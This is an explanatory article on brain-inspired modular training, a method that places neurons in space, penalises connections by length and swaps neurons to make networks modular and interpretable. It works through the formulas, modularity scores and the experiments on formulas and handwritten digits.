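# Brain-inspired modular training: neural networks with placed neurons and length-weighted penalties

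## What is a module in a neural network, and why would wiring length produce one?

Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) is a method for training artificial neural networks so that they divide into parts a person can see. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced it in May 2023. The method gives every neuron a position in space and, during training, penalises each connection in proportion to its strength and length. It also occasionally swaps the positions of two neurons if that shortens the wiring. Brains are also under pressure to limit their wiring, and they have specialised regions. The hope is that a network under similar pressure will develop similar regions.

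Modular training is meant to help mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a trained network arrives at its answers by studying its neurons and connections. *Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) starts from the idea that a network that splits into smaller modules may be much easier to interpret. A hundred neurons make 4,950 pairs, any of which might matter in a tangled network, while ten separate groups of ten neurons make only 450 pairs. Modules could also make it easier to remove a capability from a network. Cutting out a group of neurons would delete one capability and spare the rest, but only if the group does all the work for that capability and does nothing else.

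### Weights, losses and penalties

The simplest network BIMT applies to is the multilayer perceptron, whose neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a number (the weight of that connection), adds the products and a constant of its own (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and gradient descent adjusts every weight in many small steps to lower the loss. This procedure does not favour having few connections.

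An L1 penalty pushes weights toward zero by adding the term λ Σ|w| to the loss, where Σ|w| is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Reducing a weight by 0.01 lowers the penalty by the same amount whether the weight is 5 or 0.02. The push toward zero therefore stays constant as a weight shrinks, and weights that contribute little to accuracy end up close to zero. An L2 penalty, which uses squared weights, pushes less as a weight gets smaller, so it tends to leave many small weights behind. Engineers can prune the network during or after training by setting small weights to exactly zero.

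The result is a sparse network, but not necessarily a modular one. Twenty surviving connections might form two separate circuits of ten, or one tangle that touches every input and output. The L1 penalty is the same for both if their weights have the same total magnitude. BIMT includes an L1 penalty, so any modules it produces might result more from sparsity than from the length weighting.

### Three senses of "modular"

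A tiny example network has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. Its first output should be 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ, and its second when x₃ and x₄ differ. Four hidden neurons, A, B, C and D, sit in a row between the inputs and outputs. After training, A and C might read only x₁ and x₂ and feed only the first output, while B and D do the same for x₃, x₄ and the second output.

This network has structural modularity because its connections run within two groups and not between them, regardless of where the neurons are placed. It also has functional modularity, since A and C take part in one subtask and B and D in the other. It lacks anatomical modularity, which requires that neurons with a common function also have strong connections and lie close together. The two groups instead alternate along the row. Swapping B and C, along with all their weights, changes the row to A, C, B, D. Each group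 then has its own half, and the network still computes the same function.

Neurons can also respond alike without being connected. Researchers often look for functional groups by recording activity and clustering the neurons that respond alike. Suppose that x₃ always copies x₁ in the test data, that x₄ always copies x₂, and that the two halves of the network have the same weights. A then responds the same way as B, and C the same way as D, so the clustering pairs neurons that aren't connected. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) raise this worry in *Growing Brains*, which studies BIMT in recurrent networks, whose hidden neurons feed back into one another. Functional groups that depend on correlations in the inputs may disappear when the correlations change. Groups that also exist in the wiring should last longer, and a network could reuse them for later tasks.

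In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) concluded from experiments with toy networks that structural modularity does not in general guarantee functional specialisation. In their setup, modules specialised only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and did so more readily when resources were tight.

The meaning of "anatomical" varies between papers. In *Growing Brains*, the term relates function to connections and location. *KAN 2.0* (2024) borrows BIMT's neuron swaps for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, in which each connection learns a function of one variable and, in the basic design, the neurons sum their inputs. There, "anatomical modularity" means only that neurons near each other tend to have stronger connections than neurons far apart. A long chain in which every neuron connects to its two neighbours fully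 satisfies that definition but has no natural place to divide it into modules.

"Functional" also changes meaning. In *KAN 2.0* it describes the function that the whole network computes, such as whether f(x₁, …, xₙ) splits into a sum g(x₁, …, xₖ) + h(xₖ₊₁, …, xₙ). One can test for this without looking inside the network, because if the sum exists, the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is zero whenever xᵢ is an input to g and xⱼ is an input to h. The test describes the task the network has learned, but it doesn't show whether any group of neurons inside computes g.

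### A number for structural modularity

The usual score for structural modularity comes from the study of social and biological networks. For a given division of a network into groups, Newman, in *Analysis of weighted networks*, defines

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,\,j\ \text{in the same group}}\left(w_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\right)$$

Here w_ij is the weight of the connection between neurons i and j, k_i is the total weight of all connections at neuron i, and m is the total weight in the network. The sum counts each pair of neurons in both orders, and each neuron once with itself. The term k_i k_j/2m is the weight expected between i and j under the null model, in which connections are random but each neuron keeps its total weight. Q is the share of connection weight inside the groups minus the share expected under the null model.

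A Q of zero means that the division does no better than chance, and the maximum is 1. Newman's rule of thumb is that values of about 0.3 or more usually indicate a good division. Because Q depends on how the network is divided, the standard method is to search for the division with the highest Q.

Liu and colleagues computed their scores with NetworkX, a software package for analysing networks. Its documentation gives an equivalent form, which is easier to work by hand:

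$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{k_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

The sum now runs over groups. L_c is the connection weight inside group c, and k_c is the sum of k_i over its members.

Suppose a network has two unconnected pairs of neurons, and the neurons in each pair are joined by one connection of weight 1. The total weight m is 2. Each pair has L_c = 1 and k_c = 2, so it contributes 1/2 − (2/4)² = 1/4, and Q = 0.5. Adding a connection of weight 0.1 between the pairs lowers Q to about 0.45. If that connection has weight 1 instead, Q falls to about 0.17, because a third of the total weight is then between the pairs.

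Three detached pairs give m = 3. Each pair contributes 1/3 − (2/6)² = 2/9, so Q = 0.67, although the three pairs are no more cleanly separated than the two were. For n equal, fully detached groups, Q is 1 − 1/n, so it rises with the number of groups even when every division is perfect. This makes it risky to compare Q across tasks with different numbers of natural parts.

Newman assumes that weights are not negative, but a neural network's weights can be positive or negative, so an analyst must first convert them, most simply by taking absolute values. The formula also doesn't include the neurons' positions, so a swap by itself cannot raise Q. For example, the small network with hidden neurons A, B, C and D has the same Q before and after B and C change places. For the same reason, a high Q cannot show that a network has anatomical modules.

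### Why ordinary training ignores position

The swap of B and C is an instance of permutation symmetry. If any two neurons in a hidden layer are exchanged, along with their biases and all their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds the same terms in a different order, so the outputs and the loss stay the same. The L1 penalty is also unchanged because it sums the same weights. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 orderings, and training does not favor any of them because they all have the same loss and penalty.

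Liu and colleagues conjecture that brains are so much more modular than artificial networks because the distance between neurons matters in a brain. A biological neuron reaches another through an axon, the long fibre that carries its signal. A longer axon uses more energy, takes up more volume and delays the signal more, so it is more efficient for neurons that communicate heavily to be close together.

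The conjecture explains the absence of *anatomical* modules well, because permutation symmetry means that a network's layout makes no difference to standard training. It can't explain an absence of *structural* modules. A network made of two separate circuits still has them after its neurons are relabelled, so the symmetry does nothing to prevent such circuits from forming. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found some modularity in networks trained in the standard way. *Growing Brains* makes the narrower claim that, because of permutation symmetry, training puts no pressure on fully connected layers to become anatomically modular, and this seems right.

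According to the paper on brain-inspired modular training, structurally modular brains have a survival advantage because they handle certain functions locally and so react faster. A modular network need not have a lower loss than a tangled one, so ordinary training doesn't reward modularity. A penalty on connection length might supply that reward. Under such a penalty, a weight of 0.5 across four units of distance is penalized as much as a weight of 2 across one unit. Placing neurons that exchange a lot of signal close together reduces the penalty, but nearby space is limited, and the long connections tend to be those between groups of such neurons. These connections are penalized most, and they shrink toward zero if the task can do without them.

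If every part of a computation depends on every other part, a length penalty can shorten the wiring or reduce the network's accuracy, but it can't uncover separate circuits, because there are none.

### Wiring economy before BIMT

The idea that brains economise on wire is old. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that the shapes of neurons obey separate laws, which conserve cellular material, conduction delay and brain volume (Budd and Kisvárday, 2012, *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome*). Liu and colleagues list similar quantities to be minimised. But Cajal did not try to determine how much each law counts or how they interact, as *Neocortical Axon Arbors Trade-off Material and Conduction Delay Conservation* points out, and most later research focused only on conserving material, which became known as the wiring minimisation principle.

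Reducing the total length of wire can increase signal delay. Budd and Kisvárday illustrate this with an artificial neuron that must reach 80 points from a root. A branching tree uses the least wire, but signals to many points take a roundabout route. The shortest routes come from a star, which runs a direct wire to each point and so needs a great deal of wire in total. Some intermediate designs use only modestly more wire than the tree and communicate much faster. Budd and Kisvárday conclude that single cortical neurons, and perhaps the fibre tracts between cortical regions, strike such a balance. They found too little data to judge whether local circuits do.

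BIMT accounts for only one side of that balance, the material used for wiring. Its penalty sums weight times length over the whole network, so a long direct connection only adds to the penalty, even if it would save time in a brain. This omission need not be a problem for Liu and colleagues, who want legible networks rather than a model of the cortex. But because of it, the analogy with brains can motivate the penalty without validating it.

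Neuroscientists also disagree about how much of the brain's modularity wiring cost explains. The small worm *C. elegans* is a convenient test case because its neurons have the same connections from one animal to the next. *Mesoscopic Organization Reveals the Constraints Governing Caenorhabditis elegans Nervous System* gives several possible reasons for the worm's modules: clustering neurons in space may save wire, a modular layout may combine short signal paths with local processing, and the cell lineages from which neurons develop may shape the connections. For the primate cortex, *An architectonic type principle integrates macroscopic cortico-cortical connections with intrinsic cortical circuits* argues that wiring economy affects connectivity but is not the only constraint. For artificial networks, *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*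 (2025) offers a rival explanation, deriving modular wiring from a penalty motivated by noise rather than distance.

Researchers had applied the wiring idea to artificial networks before BIMT. Liu and colleagues drew on experiments by Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), among others, that evolved tiny networks under a connection cost. A closer precedent is Robert Jacobs and Michael Jordan's 1992 paper. *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections* simulated learning systems that favoured short-range connections. Those systems tended to break tasks into subtasks, and their units developed local receptive fields, meaning each unit responded to a small neighbourhood of inputs. According to *Improved robustness and functional localization in topographic CNNs through weight similarity* (2025), Jacobs and Jordan penalised each weight's size in proportion to the distance between the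 two units it joined, and neighbouring units came to respond to similar things.

That is almost the same penalty that BIMT uses. Liu and colleagues do not cite Jacobs and Jordan, and they list the length-dependent penalty among their own novel contributions, which overstates their novelty. They also claim, more carefully, to be the first to combine connection cost with gradient descent *for interpretability*. The 1992 work does not contradict this, since Jacobs and Jordan wanted to understand how modular brains develop. The other contribution that Liu and colleagues call new is the swap. Gradient descent can only adjust weights, so it can leave a neuron far from the neurons it connects to, and the swap moves that neuron to a better place.

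## How does the method place neurons, price connections and swap positions?

The formulas below follow the article that Liu and colleagues published in the journal *Entropy* in December 2023. Its expression for the length of a connection differs slightly from the one in their May 2023 preprint.

### Coordinates and lengths

A fully connected network with L layers of weights has L + 1 layers of neurons, numbered from 0 (the inputs) to L (the outputs). Layer i has n_i neurons, and neuron j of that layer sits at

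$$\mathbf{r}_{ij} = (x_{ij},\, y_{ij}) = \left(\frac{A\,j}{n_i},\; i\,y^*\right)$$

A is the width of the arrangement and y* is the gap between adjacent layers. Every layer has the same width, so neurons are closer together in layers that have more of them. With A = 2, four inputs sit at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, while a hidden layer of 20 neurons has one every 0.1. Read literally, the formula puts a lone output neuron at x = 2, the right-hand edge, so a network with one output can shorten its wiring by gathering the neurons of its last hidden layer on the right.

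The connection from neuron j in layer i−1 to neuron k in layer i has length

$$d_{ijk} = |x_{i-1,j} - x_{ik}| + y^*$$

The formula above adds the sideways distance to the gap between the layers. Liu and colleagues note that the straight-line distance would also work, but it would penalize small displacements less. If y* is 0.1, moving a neuron sideways by 0.05 makes a vertical connection 50% longer by the formula and only 12% longer in a straight line.

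In the preprint, Liu and colleagues multiply the sideways distance by A, although the coordinates already contain that factor. Taken literally, this would double every sideways distance when A = 2. The journal version drops the extra A, as do all the calculations here.

Lengths therefore run from y*, for a vertical connection, to about A + y*, for one that crosses the whole network. Liu and colleagues set A = 2 in all their experiments. With y* = 0.1, which they chose for symbolic formulas, the longest connection costs 2.1/0.1 = 21 times as much per unit of weight as the shortest. With y* = 0.5, which they chose for modular addition, the ratio is 2.5/0.5 = 5. (The true ratios are slightly lower, because the leftmost neuron sits at A/n_i and not at zero.)

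The penalty's effect also depends on spacing. In the layer of 20 neurons, with y* = 0.1, moving one end of a vertical connection over by one neuron doubles its length. In a layer of 100 neurons with y* = 0.5, the same move adds only 4%, so the penalty is nearly the same for neighbouring neurons and differs much only between regions of the layer.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, varied how steeply the penalty rises with connection length in networks that steer agents through small grid worlds. Their layers are one unit apart and one unit wide, so straight-line lengths run from 1 to about 1.41. Before applying the penalty, the researchers subtract a constant from each length. Subtracting 0.95 makes the penalty on the longest connection about nine times that on the shortest, at least for small weights. Subtracting 1 removes the penalty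 on vertical connections. The networks then kept many vertical connections and split into well-isolated modules, but those modules matched poorly with the groups of neurons whose activity was correlated, never scoring above 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Soligo and colleagues settled on 0.95. In Liu and colleagues' formula, y* similarly keeps the penalty on vertical connections above zero.

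The neurons don't have to lie in rows. For images, Liu and colleagues arrange each layer as a two-dimensional grid and measure lengths in three dimensions. In *Growing Brains*, they place 400 recurrent neurons on a 20-by-20 grid inside a unit square. Only the connections among these hidden neurons have a length, and the input and output weights get a plain L1 penalty. In that paper's main experiment, the longest hidden connection is penalized roughly three times as heavily as a neuron's connection to itself, so the penalty varies much less with length than in the formula experiments. The user chooses the space, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation because the choice may require prior knowledge of the task.

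### The connection cost and the total loss

The connection cost adds up length times absolute weight over the whole network, and biases get a similar term:

$$\ell_w = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{n_{i-1}}\sum_{k=1}^{n_i} d_{ijk}\,|w_{ijk}|, \qquad \ell_b = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{n_i} y^*\,|b_{ij}|$$

(Both published versions print the upper limits of the first sum one layer too high. The limits here match the sizes of the weight matrices.) A bias belongs to one neuron and has no length of its own, so it costs as much as a vertical connection of the same size. Training minimises

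$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,(\ell_w + \ell_b)$$

where ℓ_pred is the prediction loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If A is zero, every connection has length y* and the penalty reduces to a plain L1 penalty of strength λy*. So every weight pays a basic rate of λy*, and a positive A adds a surcharge of λ times the sideways distance.

Doubling A and y* while halving λ leaves the total loss unchanged. Only the ratio A/y* and the product λy* therefore matter, and y* can be set to 1 without loss of generality. The product is useful for comparing experiments. For modular addition, λ is a hundred times larger than for formulas and the layers are five times farther apart, so the basic rate λy* is 500 times higher.

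| Task | y* | Longest ÷ shortest | λ during training | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic formulas | 0.1 | 21 | 0.001, then 0.01, then 0.001 | 6 |
| Modular addition, permutations | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1, then 1, then 0.1 | 30 |
| In-context linear regression | 0.5 | 5 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 | 30 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.5 | 9, if both sides of the grid measure 2 | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.3 | 30 |

The last column gives k, the number of neurons per layer that the method tries to move in each round of swaps. A round takes place every S = 200 steps in all of these experiments.

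### When a weight can stay at zero

Suppose that one connection has a weight of zero and all the other weights stay fixed. Let g be the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to this weight, meaning the rate at which the loss changes as the weight moves away from zero. A small move ε in the helpful direction lowers the prediction loss by |g||ε| and raises the penalty by λd|ε|. The total loss falls only if the first amount is larger, so the weight can rest at zero whenever

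$$|g| \le \lambda\, d$$

A long connection thus has to reduce the prediction loss faster than a short one to keep a nonzero weight. In the formula experiments, when λ peaks at 0.01, the threshold is 0.001 for the shortest connections and 0.021 for the longest. In modular addition, at λ = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 2.5. A plain L1 penalty has the same threshold for all weights.

The penalty also shrinks the weights that it doesn't set to zero. Each of these settles where the gradient g of the prediction loss balances the penalty, at |g| = λd, which is short of the value that would predict best. For example, suppose the prediction loss near the best value w₀ is ½h(w − w₀)², where h measures how sharply the loss rises. The weight then settles at w₀ − λd/h, provided that this is positive. With w₀ = 1, h = 0.05 and λ = 0.01, the shortest connection in the formula experiments settles at 0.98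 and the longest at 0.58. If h is only 0.02, the gradient at zero has size 0.02, which is below the longest connection's threshold of 0.021, so that connection goes to zero, while the shortest keeps 95% of its weight.

Liu and colleagues train with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's own gradients. If a weight contributes nothing to the predictions, its whole gradient comes from the penalty, and Adam largely cancels the factor λd. Useless weights therefore shrink at about the same speed on long connections as on short ones, though length still affects which weights survive. The useless weights don't reach exactly zero, because steps of finite size keep overshooting it. BIMT as Liu and colleagues define it has no pruning step, so a finished network still contains all its connections, most of them with tiny weights.

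### Why λ rises and then falls

For symbolic formulas, λ is 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. Modular addition and permutations follow the same pattern with λ a hundred times larger. The weak start presumably gives the network time to fit the data before the penalty removes many connections. The strong middle phase then removes connections that fall below their thresholds.

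Lowering λ at the end undoes most of the shrinkage. In the example with h = 0.05, the long connection recovers from 0.58 to 0.96 when λ drops to 0.001. But the thresholds also fall by a factor of ten, so a connection removed in the middle phase might return. The long connection with h = 0.02 would return, because its gradient of 0.02 is now well above its threshold of 0.0021. It stays near zero only if shorter connections have since taken over its contribution or a neuron at one end has gone idle.

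Experiments by Soligo and colleagues suggest that this risk is real. They raised the penalty from zero to full strength between 20% and 30% of the way through training. Later they pruned all weights below 1% of the largest in their layer, held them at zero, and removed the penalty for a final stretch of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning improved the agents' performance without making the modules less isolated. In the runs without pruning, they kept the penalty on to the end, because otherwise all the weights could grow again and spoil the modularity. Liu and colleagues compromise in their last phase. They don't prune, but they keep the penalty at a tenth of its peak.

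For handwritten digits and in-context regression (predicting a value from an example given in the same input), λ only rises, taking the values 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.3 for 10,000 steps each. Training therefore ends under the strongest penalty, so the shrinkage is greatest when Liu and colleagues measure the result.

### Why gradient descent gets stuck

A useful neuron can be at the wrong end of its layer while an idle neuron occupies a much better position. The penalty would be lower if the idle neuron took over the useful one's role, but gradient descent usually can't make that change.

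In the formula experiments, each hidden neuron applies the function SiLU, x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is zero at x = 0. If a neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, its output is always zero. Changing an outgoing weight has no effect because that weight multiplies zero, and changing an incoming weight has no effect because the outgoing weights are zero. The gradients of the prediction loss with respect to these weights are therefore zero, which is below any positive threshold, so the neuron stays idle.

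Moving the job is also difficult if the idle neuron has some small weights left. To take over part of the job without altering the predictions, it needs a full copy of the working neuron's incoming weights. The two neurons can share the outgoing weights, but the penalty counts the incoming weights twice until the handover is complete. The loss therefore has to rise before it can fall, and gradient descent tends not to make such a move because it follows the loss downward. *Growing Brains* gives the same reason for the swaps, saying that without them a network that already performs well with long connections would change little and keep them.

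### How the swaps work

Every S steps, the method goes through the layers and does the following in each:

1. Score each neuron p by adding the absolute values of all its incoming and outgoing weights: s_p = Σ_r |w_rp|, where r runs over the neurons in the layers directly before and after.
2. Select the k neurons with the highest scores.
3. For each selected neuron, work out what ℓ_w would be after an exchange with every other neuron in the layer.
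4. Make the exchange that lowers ℓ_w the most. If no exchange lowers it, leave the neuron where it is.

A formula experiment of 20,000 steps has about 100 such rounds. The score doesn't depend on connection length, so neurons with strong connections score highly whether or not they are badly placed. A weakly connected neuron moves only when it is swapped with a strongly connected one.

The method can swap input and output neurons as well as hidden ones, as long as each keeps its label. Liu and colleagues turn off swapping for image pixels because the pixels' arrangement is already meaningful. Fewer swaps are possible in transformers.

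Considering only pairwise swaps, and only for k neurons in each layer, keeps the search manageable. In a layer of 100 neurons with k = 30, a round compares 30 × 99 = 2,970 swaps, whereas the number of possible orderings has 158 digits. Liu and colleagues say the computation in a round scales as O(nkL), in proportion to the width of the layers (n), k and the number of layers (L). Soligo and colleagues used nearly the same procedure on networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The penalty and the swaps together lengthened their training by 17%, mostly because of the penalty.

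### One swap, worked through

The smallest example has two inputs, a at x = 1 and b at x = 2, and two outputs, P at x = 1 and Q at x = 2. The gap y* is 0.5. Input b feeds P with a weight of 3, and input a feeds Q with a weight of 2, so the two connections cross. The other two weights are zero. Each working connection has length 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the connection cost is

$$3 \times 1.5 + 2 \times 1.5 = 7.5$$

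Exchanging P and Q makes both connections vertical, with length 0.5:

$$3 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2.5$$

The network still computes the same two outputs from the same two inputs, so the prediction loss stays the same. The plain L1 penalty still adds 3 and 2. The two connections still form two separate pairs, so by the formula in the previous section, Newman's Q is still (3/5 − 0.6²) + (2/5 − 0.4²) = 0.48. No swap changes any of these three quantities, because none of them depends on the neurons' positions.

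A swap does, however, affect later training. Before the swap, the working connections have a threshold of 1.5λ and the two idle ones, a to P and b to Q, have a threshold of 0.5λ. The swap reverses these thresholds. Suppose the gradient on the connection from a to P has size λ. Before the swap, this is above the threshold, so the weight grows and joins the two circuits. After the swap, it is below the threshold, so the circuits remain separate. The swap has no immediate effect on the modularity score Q, but it can prevent the score from falling later.

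Swaps reduce the relative penalty on whichever connections are strong at the time. Soligo and colleagues say this helps performance because the network can keep its more useful weights with a smaller penalty. But large weights early in training may partly reflect the random starting point, in which case the swaps would help entrench them.

### What the swaps cannot fix

The gain from exchanging neurons p and q has a simple form. If r stands for any neuron in the layers directly before and after, the cost changes by

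$$\Delta \ell_w = \sum_r \big(|w_{rp}| - |w_{rq}|\big)\big(|x_r - x_q| - |x_r - x_p|\big)$$

Here w_rp is the weight between r and p, in whichever direction the connection runs. In the worked example, the terms are −2 for input a and −3 for input b, which add up to the fall from 7.5 to 2.5. The gap y* drops out because an exchange within a layer doesn't affect it. Doubling A doubles every term, so the ranking of the exchanges stays the same. For a given set of weights, the method therefore makes the same swaps for any positive A and y*. These settings influence the swaps only through the weights that training produces.

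Since the method moves one neuron at a time within its own layer, it can miss improvements that need neurons in two layers to move together. Suppose an input at x = 0 feeds neuron P in the first hidden layer with a weight of 1, P feeds neuron R in the second hidden layer with a weight of 5, and R feeds an output at x = 0 with a weight of 1. Both hidden neurons are at x = 1. Leaving out the constant gaps between layers, the length-weighted penalty is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Moving either P or R alone to x = 0 raises the penalty to 6, because it stretches the strong connection between them. Moving both would reduce it to zero, but the method doesn't test joint moves. If the input and output can swap places with their neighbours, they may move toward P and R instead. If they have to stay where they are, as pixels do, the network is stuck. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their journal article that layer-by-layer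 swaps cannot resolve difficulties that involve the layout of the whole network.

### What does "L1 + Swap" penalise?

To separate the effects of BIMT's components, Liu and colleagues compare it with four simpler regimes: no penalty, L1 alone, L1 with length weighting ("L1 + Local"), and L1 with swaps ("L1 + Swap"). The definition of L1 + Swap has a gap, because Liu and colleagues remove length weighting by setting A to zero, which also disables swaps. If A is zero everywhere, all the terms in the formula for Δℓ_w vanish, so no swap lowers the penalty and L1 + Swap would be the same as L1.

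The caption to the comparison of the five regimes suggests a different procedure. According to the caption, swapping aims to reduce the *local* connection cost, so L1 + Swap also encourages locality. This probably means that gradient descent works under a plain L1 penalty, while the swaps measure lengths with a positive A. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, repeats the five regimes and describes this one as L1 regularisation with periodic swaps, which is consistent with that reading. The public code has no obvious place to check this, because KindXiaoming's GitHub repository, *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)*, lists one notebook for each of six examples, from the formulas to the handwritten digits, but none for the comparison.

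On the natural reading of L1 + Swap, the swaps can only make the network diagram tidier. Neither the prediction loss nor the plain L1 penalty depends on position, so a neuron's weights should develop the same way wherever it sits. Apart from rounding errors, the finished network should be the L1 network with its neurons reordered and the same Q. If the two networks differ in Q or in how well they withstand pruning, the cause must be something other than locality, such as a different random initialization.

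Adam could be one such cause. For every weight, it stores a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, which together set the size of the next step. Liu and colleagues describe swapping the weights but don't mention these averages. If the averages aren't swapped too, each swapped neuron is updated using the other's averages, and its steps are the wrong size for a while. With Adam's usual settings, a mismatch in the average of the gradients is practically gone after 200 steps, but about 82% of a mismatch in the average of the squares remains when the next round of swaps begins. This might change which resting point the weights reach, but not the set of possible resting points, which depends only on the loss.

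## What structure appears on formulas, toy classification and handwritten digits?

Liu and colleagues first tried BIMT on formulas, where the right structure is clear before training begins. Their practical motivation comes from symbolic regression, the search for an explicit formula that fits a set of data, which they say usually either succeeds completely or fails completely. The blog post *Symbolic Regreesion?* (the misspelling is in the title) proposes an easier goal called structure regression. If y is a sum of separate functions of x₁, x₂ and so on, discovering that it is a sum counts as success, even if nobody identifies the functions.

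### Three formulas

For each formula, Liu and colleagues drew every input at random between −1 and 1, computed the outputs, and trained a fully connected network to predict them with a mean squared error loss.

Formula (a) tests independence:

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$$

No input affects both outputs. The trained network splits into two parallel parts, one for x₁ and x₃ and the other for x₂ and x₄. Since the inputs start in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the two parts can sit side by side only if swaps reorder the inputs.

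Formula (b) tests feature sharing. Its three outputs are x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². After training, one hidden layer has three active neurons, which carry the three squares. Computing x₁² separately for each output would have required three sets of weights and increased the penalty. A plain L1 penalty also discourages this duplication. The network can't divide into detached modules because all three outputs depend on x₁.

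Formula (c) tests compositionality, meaning that one step of a calculation builds on another:

$$y = \sqrt{(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (x_3 - x_4)^2} = \sqrt{I}$$

The natural way is to compute I and then take its square root. One of the network's last layers has a single active neuron, and Liu and colleagues report that its activation is highly correlated with I.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a layer has only one active neuron, everything the output depends on passes through it, so its activation must determine y. It could do so by carrying I, y or something in between. For inputs drawn this way, y has a correlation of about 0.97 with its square, so a neuron carrying y would also be "highly correlated" with I.

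Plotting the output against the neuron's activation gives better evidence. If the neuron carried y, the plot would be a straight line, but Liu and colleagues find a curve close to a square root. Their preprint also gives an expression for this curve in terms of the network's weights, but the printed expression equals about 0.80 at the low end of the range, where the square root is zero. The network's typical error on this formula is about 0.04, so a misprint seems more likely than a bad fit.

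### How a sparse network computes a square

These networks have so few visible connections that one might expect them to fit badly. Liu and colleagues answer this by writing out the functions that the remaining weights compute. The building block is again SiLU, σ(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For large positive x it is close to x, and for large negative x it is close to zero. Near zero it bends, and there σ(z) is approximately z/2 + z²/4, a straight line plus a parabola. Subtracting the right straight line therefore leaves something close to a square. The network for formula (a) uses

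$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x)$$

At x = 1, σ(1.53) is about 1.258. Multiplying by 1.84 gives 2.314, and subtracting 1.33 leaves 0.98, close to the correct value of 1. The network for formula (b) has a more elaborate version, in which two neurons feed a third:

$$x^2 \approx 0.35\,\sigma\big[1.41\,\sigma(2.64x) + 1.99\,\sigma(-1.80x + 0.05)\big]$$

| x | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
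| x² | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Version in network (a) | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Version in network (b) | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.98 |

The first version is lopsided because the straight line doesn't cancel completely. Cancelling it would take about −1.41x, so a slope of roughly 0.08 is left over, which raises the right side and lowers the left. The second version isn't lopsided, and its error at these five points is at most 0.03.

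An ordinary layered network has no direct connection from an input to an output, so the term −1.33x must also pass through hidden neurons, presumably using the nearly straight part of SiLU. The printed formula leaves these neurons out, so the true circuit is a little larger than the formula shows.

The other pieces of formula (a) work in a similar way, though less accurately in places. The preprint labels one expression sin x, but it approximates sin πx, the function the network had to learn. It gives 1.05 instead of 1 at x = 0.5, and 0.30 instead of 0 at x = 1. The expression for the cube gives 0.985 instead of 1 when x₁ + x₃ is 1. When the sum is 2, its maximum, the expression gives 6.9 instead of 8, but sums that large are rare.

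### Two moons

The points in the two-moon dataset form two interlocking crescents in a plane, one for each class. The network receives a point's two coordinates and produces a score for each class. Liu and colleagues trained it much as they did the formula networks, with λ = 0.01 and a loss suited to classification (cross-entropy). The trained network had six useful hidden neurons.

The paper divides the training into three phases. For the first 1,000 steps, the network mostly learns to fit the data and loses few connections. From step 1,000 to step 3,000, it becomes much sparser, but both outputs keep connections to hidden neurons. After step 3,000, the connections to the second output disappear, and all the useful neurons connect to the first output.

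The third phase makes sense because the softmax, the final step that turns the two scores into probabilities, depends only on the difference between them. One score can therefore stay constant while the other varies with the input, and the network avoids the penalty for a second set of connections.

To see what each remaining weight does, Liu and colleagues set the weights to zero one at a time and redrew the boundary between the classes. Each removal caused some misclassifications. They also write the whole network as a formula with five neurons, in which one takes the second coordinate as input, three take the first, and another combines them. However, they count six neurons in the preprint's text. In the formula, a first-layer neuron also connects directly to the output, which a layered network doesn't allow, so the sixth neuron probably relays that signal.

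The result is a circuit small enough for a person to analyze by hand, but it is hard to call it modular, because all of its parts contribute to one score and removing any of them causes errors. According to the published peer-review record, one of the journal's reviewers similarly questioned whether some of the networks had modules at all and asked for a measurement with Newman's method. Liu and colleagues added the Q scores in response.

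### Handwritten digits

The largest fully connected network in the study classifies 28-by-28-pixel images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It has three layers of weights and uses the three-dimensional layout.

During training, the network loses its connections to pixels near the edge of the image, so it uses a shrinking region of the image. Liu and colleagues point out that the edge pixels are always zero. Length weighting is not needed to explain this effect, since a plain L1 penalty would also shrink these useless weights.

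In the first hidden layer, 38 neurons have large weights. Liu and colleagues drew each neuron's incoming weights as an image and found patterns more complex than edge detectors, which relate distant parts of the image to some extent. This is slightly surprising, since Jacobs and Jordan's similar penalty produced units that each responded to a small neighbourhood. The result suggests that BIMT's penalty, at the settings used here, was not strong enough to confine each neuron to a small patch.

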